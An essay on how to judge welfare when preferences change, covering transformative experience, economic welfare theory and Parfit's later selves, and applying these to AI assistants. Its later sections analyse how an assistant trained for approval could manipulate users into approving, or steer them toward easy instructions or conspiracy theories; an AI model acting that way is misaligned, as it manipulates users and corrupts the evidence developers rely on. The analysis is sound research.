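Paul bases premise 3 on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul thinks that prospective parents are in Mary's position, and that babysitting a niece doesn't help much. One could object that parenthood is less like seeing a new colour than like living for years with an unfamiliar mixture of familiar things, such as tiredness, worry and affection. Someone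 who made this objection would probably still grant that the mixture can surprise new parents.

The weak point is the step from 3 to 4. I don't need to pass a kidney stone to know that I should avoid it, because other people's reports are enough.

 Testimony can convey how good or bad an experience is without conveying what it is like.

Paul replies that parents' experiences differ, and that childless people can't tell which parents they would resemble. Crooked Timber's *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013), a shorter version that she wrote with Kieran Healy, makes the same point. But Paul concedes that if you had a perfect duplicate who had a child and then told you what values to assign, you could use decision theory, even though she doubts that the duplicate could teach you what having a child is like. Although she dismisses the case as science fiction, it means that the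 obstacle is the quality of the evidence, and real parents who resemble you in some ways still provide some evidence, though of lower quality.

A couple can then treat the value of parenthood as uncertain. Suppose they set the value of staying childless at 0, and think there is a 50% chance that parenthood would be worth +40, a 30% chance that it would make no difference and a 20% chance that it would be worth −50. The expected value of having a child is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−50) = 10, so they should have one. The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued for more than a decade that people can rationally decide whether to try for a child, most recently in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025).

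Paul would say that the couple made those numbers up. She compares them to someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian spread. That person can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as outcomes, but doesn't know how intense either would be. Yet Paul also allows that a large cash reward could make it rational to try Vegemite, whatever it tastes like. That is true only if people can put some limit on how bad an unfamiliar taste could be. If they can do this for Vegemite, it's hard to see why they can't do it at all for having children, though the limits will be much wider.

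Surveys could narrow a couple's uncertainty about how they would find parenthood. In the research that Paul cites, no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children, whatever their income, marital status or education, although one study found greater life satisfaction among fathers. Parents and non-parents also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't show how a child would affect a particular couple. Paul finds it bizarre to decide by such figures, because Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, would have to stay childless because of an average. But Sally can weigh the average alongside her lifelong wish for children, which is itself some evidence about how she would find parenthood.

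The uncertainty reply therefore seems to refute the claim that no rational choice is possible on this basis. Paul's claim that people overestimate what they can learn by imagining is better supported. A parent who hears about the disappointing surveys and says "I knew I'd be different" probably didn't know that beforehand.

Better evidence doesn't remove the difficulty in premise 5. Suppose the couple learn for certain that they will care less about their careers and be glad they had the child. This outcome might be bad by their present standards but good by their later ones. An Oxford University Press blog post discusses whether they should go by their present values, their future values or some compromise, and Richard Pettigrew has proposed weighting the values of past, present and future selves. One objection to the premise is that it exaggerates the change, since someone who comes to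 put her daughter before her job may have valued caring for others all along. Where the change is deep, though, later gladness is hard to interpret. Some parents may be glad because they have adapted to a situation they can't easily reverse, much as the fox is glad not to have the grapes he can't reach.

### Big decisions and aspiration

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this problem before Paul did. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) suggests that decision theory fits only ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or for the universe at its largest scale. In an earlier paper, *Opting*, she uses "opting" to mean knowingly making a big decision that will transform the person who makes it. She contrasts opting with converting, as in a religious conversion, and with drifting, where someone ends up with a different life without facing the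 choice.

Agnes Callard thinks that this picture puts too much weight on the moment of decision. According to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, Callard's 2018 book, people become parents gradually. They imagine having children, watch other people's children and try to learn what parenthood involves, often with false starts. The moment when they say "let's go for it" comes in the middle of this process, which Callard calls aspiration. An aspirant works towards a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, a student might take a music class because she wants to appreciate music more than she does now.

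The student can't cite the full value of music as her reason, because she doesn't see it yet, and if she only wanted an easy credit she wouldn't be aspiring to anything. Callard argues that she acts on a *proleptic* reason, which has two sides. One is something that already appeals to her, perhaps the pleasure of a tune she knows. The other is the value she hopes to understand better, and she knows that her present idea of it is inadequate. An ordinary reason, such as trust in friends who tell her that music is worth the effort, wouldn't explain why she is dissatisfied with her own listening and keeps trying to correct it.

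Aspiration eases the worry about changing values more than the worry about ignorance. If a woman has spent years growing into the idea of being a mother, the values she will have later aren't entirely foreign to her now, but she still can't try parenthood before committing to it. The account also doesn't cover people who change without aspiring to, such as Daniel after his accident. Working hard towards a value you only half understand doesn't show that the value deserves the work. A recruit to a cult may study as earnestly as the music student, and feel as sure that there is something she hasn't understood yet.

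## How economists judge welfare when tastes change

The music student and the couple deciding about a child choose for themselves, but governments face a similar difficulty when they choose for other people, because a policy can change the tastes of those who live with it. Economists have mostly judged policies by people's own preferences, not by what a planner thinks is good for them. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, traces this approach back at least to Vilfredo Pareto. It works well as long as preferences stay the same. When the economy influences them, the standard changes along with what it is used to judge, which von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares to a measuring rod that changes length with the table it is supposed to measure.

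Suppose a town can subsidise either its cinema or its concert hall. Under the cinema subsidy, a resident called Mira sees 8 films and 2 concerts a year. Under the concert subsidy, she would see 4 films and 9 concerts. Mira misses whatever she is used to. If she is used to a films and b concerts, her dissatisfaction with a year of f films and c concerts is

D = a/f + b/c

Lower is better, and a year just like her usual one always scores 2. The town has subsidised the cinema for years, so a is 8 and b is 2. By these tastes the concert plan scores 8/4 + 2/9 = 2.22, which is worse than her usual year. If the town goes ahead and Mira gets used to the plan, a becomes 4 and b becomes 9. The concert year then scores 2 and going back to the old one would score 4/8 + 9/2 = 5, so the policy that was bad by her old tastes is good by her new ones.

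A move can also be good by a person's old tastes and bad by their new ones. For example, someone in a quiet village might long for the city, move there, and within a year long for the village.

A policy that gave Mira 9 films and 3 concerts would be easy to judge, since it is better than 8 and 2 by either set of tastes. A policy is harder to judge when it gives people more of one thing and less of another. Comparing scores across her two sets of tastes doesn't help, because D only ranks options for someone with given habits. Both familiar years score 2, but that doesn't mean she is equally happy in them.

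### Wants that producers create

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in rich countries creates many of the wants it satisfies, through advertising and people's desire to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. People defend growing production by pointing to the wants it satisfies, but if the effect is real, satisfying those wants doesn't show that the extra production was urgent, and the money might do more good in schools and parks.

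Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that the argument was a new version of an old socialist claim that scarcity is no longer the problem. He pointed out that hardly any wants are innate beyond food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but this doesn't make literature unimportant. He also denied that any one producer determines what people want, because each competes with many others and with the rest of the culture.

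Hayek is right that a want can come from outside and still matter, as with Amy, who loved the tennis her parents had forced on her. But Galbraith doesn't need to claim that created wants are worthless. If a firm makes people want something and then sells it to them, their satisfaction doesn't show that they are better off than if the firm had done neither. To find out, we would need a way to measure the gain, which neither Hayek nor Galbraith supplied.

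### Advertising judged by old and new tastes

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, proposed a way to judge advertising without choosing between the tastes people have before a campaign and the ones they have after it. They held one set of tastes fixed and used it to value what people consumed with and without the advertising. If the advertising is excessive even by the tastes it produced, which should be the standard most favourable to it, economists don't need to decide which tastes count. Dixit and Norman examined monopoly, oligopoly and competition between differentiated brands, and concluded that advertising is excessive even when welfare includes the firms' profits.

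Suppose a brewery sells a million bottles and is considering another £50,000 of advertising. The advertising would bring in £40,000 of profit on extra bottles and let the brewery charge a penny more per bottle, which is worth another £10,000. The brewery would just break even, so this is where it stops. But the £10,000 is paid by people who were buying the beer anyway, so society would spend £50,000 to gain £40,000. In general, the change in welfare from a little more advertising is the change in profit minus the price rise times the quantity sold. A firm that advertises until the change in profit is zero therefore advertises too much whenever advertising raises the price.

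Shapiro (1980), commenting in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman's calculation fails when there is more than one consumer. Before the campaign, the beer goes to the people who want it most by their old tastes. After the campaign, somebody else may want it most, and by the new tastes, giving it to that person is a gain. The calculation leaves out this gain because it assumes the original distribution was efficient by the new tastes.

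Their method also gives no answer when the two standards conflict, as they do for Mira. And because it always holds tastes fixed while comparing what people consume, it can't show whether acquiring the new taste was itself good or bad for anyone.

### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

Another response is to deny that tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They argue that economists should explain changes in behaviour by looking for changes in incomes or prices, including implicit prices.

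The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that what people ultimately want is music *appreciation*, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill:

M = M(t, S)

Here, t is the time spent listening and S is the listener's stock of musical skill, which grows with past listening and education. They call such a stock consumption capital. If an hour gives a novice one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, the experienced listener needs only twenty minutes per unit. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because each unit takes less time, just as people buy more strawberries in June because the price is lower.

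With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the stock, so a given amount of euphoria takes more heroin and costs more. Users then consume less euphoria. But if they cut back only a little as the price rises, their heroin use grows even as their euphoria falls, although their tastes haven't changed.

If this is right, the standard for judging welfare never changed, and economists can use it to compare whole lives. Stigler and Becker say that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. They also suggest that taxing a harmful addiction mostly takes money from addicts without reducing their use much.

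Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be directly proved, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. A critic writing for the Mises Institute complains that they have defined changes of taste out of existence, and the complaint has some merit. Suppose Mira comes to prefer concerts to films. She may have learned to hear more in concerts, which is a gain, or become less able to enjoy films, which is a loss. Stigler and Becker suggest that a habit is probably beneficial if demand responds strongly to price, and probably harmful if it responds weakly. But this test separates the two cases only if their account of skills is correct.

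The theory also fits some changes badly. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects reversed their choice when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, which happened too quickly for a build-up of skill to explain it. When the new parent stops caring about her career, an economist can always say that she wanted "fulfilment" all along and that work has become a less efficient way of producing it. This saves the theory but gives no independent way to find out whether she gained.

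### Improvements that don't run in a circle

Von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change and asks what pattern of change would still let economists speak of progress. His definitions run as follows:

- The preferences *induced* by a basket of goods are the ones a person settles into by living with it.
- Preferences are *adaptive* if anyone who prefers basket y to basket x while used to x also prefers y once used to y. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after moving there.
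- An *improvement sequence* is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each one to the basket before it, by the preferences that the earlier basket induced.

Elster had treated such adaptation as a reason to distrust preferences, but von Weizsäcker argues that it makes welfare economics possible. He proves that if preferences are adaptive, and some further conditions hold, no improvement sequence (a series of steps that each look like an improvement to the person at the time) leads back to its starting point. Economists can then rank one basket above another if an improvement sequence leads from the second to the first.

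Mira, for example, would reject moving directly from 8 films and 2 concerts to 4 films and 9 concerts. But she would welcome 6 films and 4 concerts, which scores 8/6 + 2/4 = 1.83. Once used to that, she would welcome 4 films and 9 concerts too, which now scores 6/4 + 4/9 = 1.94.

No other series of welcome steps could take her back. A step is an improvement only if a/f + b/c is below 2, which means the two fractions average less than 1. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so (a × b)/(f × c) must also be below 1. Every improvement therefore raises films times concerts. This product has already gone from 16 to 24 to 36, so further improvements cannot return it to 16.

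Von Weizsäcker calls that product a quasi-utility function. It ranks baskets for Mira whatever she is used to. An economist could infer it from her behaviour, because if prices stayed the same for long enough, she would drift towards spending equal amounts on films and concerts, which is what someone maximising the product would do.

Without the further conditions, adaptive preferences can lead a person in a circle. Imagine someone who, while living in Berlin, ranks Paris first, Berlin second and Rome last. In Paris the order becomes Rome, Paris, Berlin, and in Rome it becomes Berlin, Rome, Paris. These preferences are adaptive, yet this person would willingly move from Berlin to Paris to Rome and back to Berlin. Von Weizsäcker rules this out by assuming that preferences vary continuously, that people want more of each good, and that tastes differ from one another in a regular way. Even then,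 the result can fail for people who tire of whatever they have, like the villager who longs for the city and then for the village. Each move would count as an improvement, but the villager could keep ending up back at the start. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences anti-adaptive in an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005).

He needs one more premise to draw conclusions about welfare from the mathematics. This is the improvement axiom, under which people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way, as long as they don't expect to go in a circle. He considers this a weak assumption, but Alice's first request to her assistant seems to be a counterexample. She expected to welcome the burger when the time came, but asked the assistant to refuse it anyway. A recommender could similarly lead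 Bob to conspiracy theories by small steps, each of which he welcomed.

People's later approval of a change is even weaker evidence that it was an improvement. Von Weizsäcker praises entrepreneurs who launch things that most people would at first reject and later accept, and he takes that acceptance as proof of improvement. But if the town forced Mira back from concerts to films, she would eventually prefer her film year too, even though she would have dropped from 36 to 16 by his own ranking.

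### Choices and worldviews

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without a theory of what lies behind people's choices. Roughly, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. This criterion never overrules her choices, and under weak assumptions it never ranks options in a circle, but it often gives no ranking. Mira picks films when she is used to films and concerts when she is used to concerts, so it ranks neither above the other, though 9 films and 3 concerts is still better than 8 films and 2 concerts.

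Oddly, this caution means that someone influencing Mira's choices could remove a ranking by changing just one of them. If she had always chosen concerts over films, an advertisement that got her to choose films once would be enough. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, which in practice means setting some choices aside. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on second-order preferences, suggests asking people whether they identify with a preference or with the change that led to it.

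In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues suppose that people partly choose their own tastes by adopting worldviews. A person considering a new worldview gives it the value

(1 − λ) × U(new worldview, resulting action) + λ × U(current worldview, resulting action)

where U is how good the action is according to that worldview, and λ is the weight on the current one. Say Mira values her film year at 10. As a convinced concertgoer she would value the concert year at 16, but by her current lights it is worth only 4. Converting is then worth 16 − 12λ, so she converts if λ is below one half. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that sets these weights mindset flexibility.

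This describes how someone might decide, but it doesn't show that her λ is the right one for a government to use. It also requires the 16 and the 10 to be comparable, whereas von Weizsäcker holds that comparing utilities across different tastes has no economic meaning.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly, and measure welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. Some use this approach to justify nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

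Suppose Alice orders soup when it is first on the menu and salad when the salad is first. Even with perfect information, full attention and flawless logic, she might still feel more like soup when she sees it first, and feeling like soup isn't an error of reasoning. So there may be no answer to what she "really" prefers. Sugden adds, in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, that such hidden preferences don't help explain what people choose.

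Defenders can reply that corrected preferences could be the most coherent version of the preferences someone already has, rather than the preferences of an inner person. That works when one choice clearly rests on a false belief or an arithmetic mistake. But when two coherent versions fit equally well, as they do for the soup and the salad, somebody has to pick one, and it is hard to see how that would still recover Alice's own preference. The objection directly affects Bernheim and Rangel, who define welfare by choices, only once they decide which choices to discard.

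If Mira's town asked these economists whether to subsidise films or concerts, they would need different information:

| Approach | What it needs to know | Result for Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Dixit and Norman | What she would pay for each option by her old and new tastes, plus costs and profits | None, because the two standards disagree |
| Stigler and Becker | Her unchanging deeper preferences, and how experience affects what she gets from each hour | Depends on whether she gained a skill or lost one |
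| Von Weizsäcker | Whether her tastes are adaptive, and what she buys once they have settled | Concerts |
| Bernheim and Rangel | What she chooses in every situation that counts | None, unless some choices don't count |
| Bernheim and colleagues | How she values each year under each worldview, on one scale, and her λ | Concerts if λ is below one half |
| Correcting her mistakes | Which of her choices are errors, and what she would choose without them | None, if both preferences survive correction |

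## Current, future, past or reflectively endorsed preferences as the target

Most of the disagreement about Mira is over whether to count her tastes before the change or after it. Developers of an assistant that acts for someone over many years face the same question, because any objective they give it will favour the person at one time over the same person at another. They could have it serve what the person wants now, wanted earlier, will want later, or would want after thinking it through.

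### What the person wants now

The case for current preferences is that people have authority over their own choices. Alice is an adult, and what she eats for dinner is up to her. An assistant that refuses her the burger for her own good is treating her like a child. If it is wrong, she can't correct it, because it already discounts what she tells it.

This assumes that her request at six o'clock deserves that respect, which is doubtful if hunger and a bad day produced it. Current preferences can also conflict when no impulse is involved. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in books, films and conversation. He sees no value in frivolity but wishes he did, a little. His friend Gail has the balance right, and he is sure he would become more like her if they spent more time together. Both his tastes and his meta-preference are current, but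 an assistant that planned his weekend by his tastes would book a lecture, while one that followed his meta-preference would book a comedy with Gail.

Nor does serving current preferences stop an assistant from changing them, since tomorrow's preferences will be current tomorrow. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider an assistant with a reward R(s, c) that depends on the situation s and on the instruction c that the user has given. If the assistant maximises the total over time,

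R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + R(s₃, c₃) + …

then it scores higher when the instructions are easy to satisfy, so it gains by talking the user into easy ones. Helping Alice keep to a diet is hard, and ordering burgers isn't.

### Promises to an earlier self

Alice asked for refusals when she was thinking clearly, and she meant them for a time when she wouldn't be. The best argument for letting earlier preferences like hers win is that people know their own weaknesses and can't protect themselves against temptation if others drop the plan as soon as they ask.

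The argument doesn't cover everything a person used to want. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to play in a band, then lost the desire completely and committed herself to physics. If a band and a university both make her offers on the same day, few people would tell her to join the band because she had wanted that for longer. She never asked anyone to hold her to her earlier wish. It is harder to know what to do when someone did ask, and then changed their mind for reasons unrelated to temptation.

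Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

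Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's begging because addiction clouds his judgement, whereas the nobleman's judgement is clear. People usually think that a person of sound mind can release others from promises made to him. If the wife's promise still holds, Parfit argues, she must have made it to someone who is in some sense no longer there. He thinks that what matters in personal identity is a set of connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. The cynical middle-aged man may be only a "later self" of the young socialist, and so unable to release her.

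In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that if the two selves are that separate, the young one had no right to give away the older one's inheritance. Parfit himself finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Beck adds that if the husband has ceased to exist, his wife is a widow, and that she too will have changed over twenty years, perhaps so much that the promise no longer binds her.

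Much of the sympathy for the wife's refusal probably comes from sympathy for the peasants. Suppose the young man had been a hard landlord who feared that age would make him generous, and had made his wife promise never to let him give land away. At fifty he wants to give it to the peasants. Hardly anyone would want her to refuse, although the order of events is the same. So a preference doesn't have authority just because it came earlier. An assistant that always enforced the earlier instruction would hold Alice to her diet even if she had decided, after a month of calm thought, that long dinners with friends mattered more to her than a few extra years of life.

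### Approval after the fact

Later preferences are informed by more experience. A student who has learned to hear more in music can better judge whether the class was worth taking than she could when she enrolled. Teachers and parents often act in the hope that someone will thank them in ten years.

Pettigrew shows that the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" can fail even when nobody is trying to influence anyone. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, though she will have a different child. Whichever child she has, she will love that one and be glad she didn't have the other. Since she would be glad of either choice, her future gladness is a very bad reason not to wait.

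Pettigrew objects that this kind of reasoning ignores what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison. For example, someone choosing between a bleak novel and a light one may be glad to have read whichever they chose, but still be much happier after the light one.

When an assistant can influence the person, there is a further problem:

1. What the assistant does affects what the person later prefers.
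2. So it can get her approval in two ways. It can do something that she would have approved of anyway, or it can change her until she approves of what it did.
3. Changing her until she approves doesn't require doing her any good.
4. Her approval looks the same either way.
5. So her approval doesn't show that the assistant served her well.
6. An assistant trained to win approval will get it in whichever way is easier.
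7. So the harder its developers train it to win approval, the less that approval may tell them.

Suppose an assistant serves 60 of its 100 users well. All 60 approve of it, as do 10 of the other 40. A user who approves then has a 60 in 70 chance, about 86%, of being someone it served well. After more training, the assistant serves the same 60 people well but has learned to win over the other 40. Everyone now approves, so the chance falls to 60%. This is the same as the share of all users it serves well, so a user's approval no longer gives the developers any evidence that the assistant served that user well.

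Someone could reject the third step by saying that a person's good is whatever she later approves of. But then an assistant that made Alice content with poor health would have served her as well as one that made her healthy and equally content, which is hard to believe.

The fourth step is easier to attack, because there is evidence besides the approval itself. Developers could check whether Alice still approves once she learns how the assistant changed her mind, which is close to Colburn's test for covert influence. They could also check whether similar people who never used the assistant come to the same view. These are good tests, but they support the conclusion because they judge the change by something other than approval. They can also fail, since in Carroll and colleagues' story Alice approves even of how she came to her new view.

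Forbidding assistants to win people's approval by changing them isn't a solution, because a good music teacher does the same thing. The student's approval is worth something because she can now hear things that were in the music all along. To tell her case from Alice's, we would have to look at how each person's preferences changed.

### Sharing the decision between selves

If no single time of life has full authority, perhaps each should have some. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves and adding up their views:

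V = w₁ × U(past) + w₂ × U(present) + w₃ × U(future)

Each U is how much that self values the outcome, and the weights add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the person averages over the possibilities using her present beliefs.

In an example from Pettigrew, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She likes some independence at work, which conservation offers and the police don't. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects police work would teach her to value conformity. Her past and present selves value the police career at 2, while the self she would become in the police values it at 18. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same, and her past, present and future selves all value it at 6.

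Let w be the weight on her future self. The police career is then worth 2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w, or 2 + 16w, and it beats conservation if w is above 0.25. If w is 0.2, the police career is worth 5.2 and she should choose conservation. Raising w to 0.3 makes it worth 6.8, so she should join the police, even though she has learned nothing new about either job.

Like Bernheim and colleagues' formula, this sum needs the selves' values to be on one scale. It is also easy to exploit. If police training could make Aneri's later self value the career at 42, a weight of just over 10% would reverse the decision. Any fixed weight above zero would reverse it if the later self valued the career highly enough.

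Pettigrew answers that the weight on another self shouldn't be fixed. People are less closely connected to selves whose values are far from their own, so they can give those selves less weight. In his example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that when he retires he will want it for his children. More extreme wishes would have more influence at a given weight, but they also receive less weight, and Pettigrew thinks the two effects balance out. Whether they do depends on how quickly the weight falls. If Aneri's later self values the police career at k, the weight on that self has to stay below 4/(k − 2) to keep her in conservation, and nothing guarantees that it will.

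Discounting future selves whose values are far from the present ones also counts against changes for the better. Suppose Rosa, who never went to school, would come to love reading if she joined an evening class. Her future self's values would be far from her present ones, so that self's preferences would get little weight in deciding whether she should join.

It also matters who sets the weights. Pettigrew suggests that they should reflect how connected a person is to her other selves, through shared memories and values and through sacrifices that earlier selves made for her. This still allows a wide range of weights. If Aneri sets them today, her present self still decides, and a later Aneri might set them differently. If the developers set them, strangers decide how much each of her selves counts. An assistant could instead infer the weights from her behaviour, but then it could influence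 the weights too. Letting Aneri set them, and change them later, is probably the least bad option, though she would need some protection from being talked into a change.

### Asking only the self who lives the life

Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) uses no weights. It assesses each life by how much a person would favour it while leading it, and disregards what she would have thought of it while leading a different one.

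Suppose someone can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden. The numbers, from one of Bykvist's cases, represent how she would feel about each life. A positive number means she favours that life, and zero means she is indifferent to it.

| | Her view of the Oxford life | Her view of the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| While living in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| While living in Sweden | 8 | 6 |

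Bykvist concludes that life in Sweden is better for a woman who would rank Oxford above Sweden wherever she lived. The conclusion rests on comparing how she would feel about each life while living it. She would be indifferent to her life in Oxford, which scores 0, and would like her life in Sweden, which scores 6. If she regrets not living in Oxford while she is in Sweden, that regret has already lowered her rating of her Swedish life, so it would be a mistake to count it again.

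This is an attractive way to compare lives that nobody has tampered with. It would favour Aneri joining the police, by 18 to 6, without needing any weights. But the result depends entirely on the preferences of the self that the choice creates, so this rule is the most vulnerable to manufactured approval. If an assistant could make someone adore a bleak life, the rule would count that life as excellent for her. Bykvist assumes that the preferences in his examples are already rational, autonomous and authentic, and he leaves the creation of new preferences for another time. But when an influential assistant is involved, the dispute is about whether the new preferences are authentic.

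### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps later preferences deserve respect only when they come from knowing more or thinking better. If so, an assistant could aim directly at a person's idealised preferences, the ones she would have under better conditions, whether or not she ever comes to have them. It wouldn't need her approval, so it would have less reason to manufacture it.

The idea is older than AI. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral judgements are about what an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation and has no stake in the outcome. In the 1980s Peter Railton applied a similar idea to what is good for one person. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his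 actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton's test is what the informed self would want the actual self to want, rather than what he would want for himself, because someone fully informed might have no use for, say, a doctor's advice.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, extended the idea to humanity, proposing coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had developed further together. Under this proposal, if someone asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond that is in box B, the AI should give him box B. It should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

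When a mistake of fact explains the request, as it does for Lonnie, this approach is hard to fault. The objections concern *full* information. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one could have first-hand knowledge of every life open to them, because some lives depend on not knowing the others. Someone who has lived in ten cities can't find out what it is like to have spent a contented life in one village without ever seeing a city. Wiping her memory between lives might help, but she would still need all the memories back to compare the lives, and it is unclear what that would do to her. Sobel also worried that someone with full information might see our ordinary lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

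Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995: what people can appreciate depends on their character, so someone able to appreciate every possible life would need traits that don't fit together in one person. And if information changed Alice that much, it is unclear why she should care what the resulting person wanted. Railton's version helps a little, because the informed self only gives advice. But advice has authority only if the adviser understands and shares enough of what matters to the person receiving it.

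A more modest approach would correct particular errors in a person's preferences and leave the rest alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution of this kind. It works when people are learning what they already wanted, but helps little when their values themselves have changed through drift, choice or transformation, because the new values needn't be better informed than the old ones.

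Even perfect information may not bring someone's possible selves into agreement. Bykvist considers a bachelor who wants to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards. Once he learns that he wouldn't, he stops wanting to marry, and the conflict disappears. But another man may think that marriage is sacred whether or not anyone, including him, favours it. Learning that he will stop believing this gives him no reason to give up the belief now. Defining ideal preferences as those that track what is truly worth wanting would make the preferences redundant, Bykvist points out, because we would need to know what is worth wanting before we could say what the ideal self prefers.

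The order of a person's experiences during reflection can also affect what they end up wanting. Suppose Aneri reflects by spending a month with police officers and a month with conservation officers. If she starts with the police, she may come to value discipline and find the conservation officers aimless. If she starts with conservation, the police may seem rigid. In both cases she meets the same people, hears the same arguments and thinks as carefully as anyone could ask. But she ends up wanting different things, so there may be no single answer to what she would want after reflection.

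An assistant that organises or predicts Aneri's reflection therefore has to choose a route, and the manufactured-approval argument applies again with a small change. If the prediction starts from who she was before she met the assistant, it can't gain by altering the real Aneri, but it can still gain by choosing a route that ends in approval of something easy to provide. Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where wishes converge reduces this danger, but the AI would have no guidance on the choices where people most need it.

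### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences, idealised or not, are the wrong target. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, as a doctor or a teacher does, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. They think developers are partly doing this already. When raters compare two answers, they usually judge which better meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than which they would personally enjoy.

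The standard for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It can put a person's values ahead of a passing request, and it doesn't help one person harm another.

This view makes Alice's case more manageable. For example, people could agree that when a user asks an assistant in advance to refuse a later request, it should do so, remind them that they asked for this, and let them cancel the arrangement with a day's notice. This would protect Alice against a craving without binding her permanently, and nobody would have to decide which of her preferences reflect her real self.

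But this approach still requires us to say which changes are acceptable. A good assistant lets people's values grow through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection or even drift, and avoids manipulating people. The other targets give no way to distinguish acceptable change from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to provide one either. They leave it to society to decide collectively what a good assistant does.

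AI systems can influence that decision too. People who have used assistants for years will judge the quality of assistance partly by what they are used to. If assistants constantly reassure people, users may come to see reassurance as part of the job and write it into the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want systems that adapt as norms change, and suggest that AI might help people negotiate new norms, which would give it more direct influence over the standard.

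Norms are at least harder to shift than one person's preferences, because they are public, many people have to accept them, and developers can write them down before a system has any users. If an assistant wears down Alice's resolve, that doesn't change the standard for judging the assistant, so her neighbour or a regulator can still object. This protection is weaker when the same few assistants talk to all of these people. It is also weaker where people can't agree, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then allow systems to follow norms that people *would* agree on. Someone, or some AI, has to predict that agreement, and the result may depend on who speaks first and which arguments come up, much as Aneri's choice depended on which officers she met first.

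## A formal model of changing preferences and eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues use a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, to make it possible to calculate what a system built to serve someone's current, earlier or later preferences would do, which can't be worked out from moral arguments alone. An ordinary Markov decision process describes step-by-step decisions with one fixed reward function, whereas a DR-MDP has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person might be in. The system's actions can affect that state of mind.

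The model has five parts:

- The *states* s describe the world outside the person, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- The *cognitive states* θ cover whatever in the person's mind affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- The *actions* a are the things the system can do, and one of them is nothing.
- The *transition function* T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state. Influence enters the model here, because θ′ can depend on a.
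- The *reward functions* R_θ(s, a, s′) give the score that the person would assign to an action and its result while in cognitive state θ.

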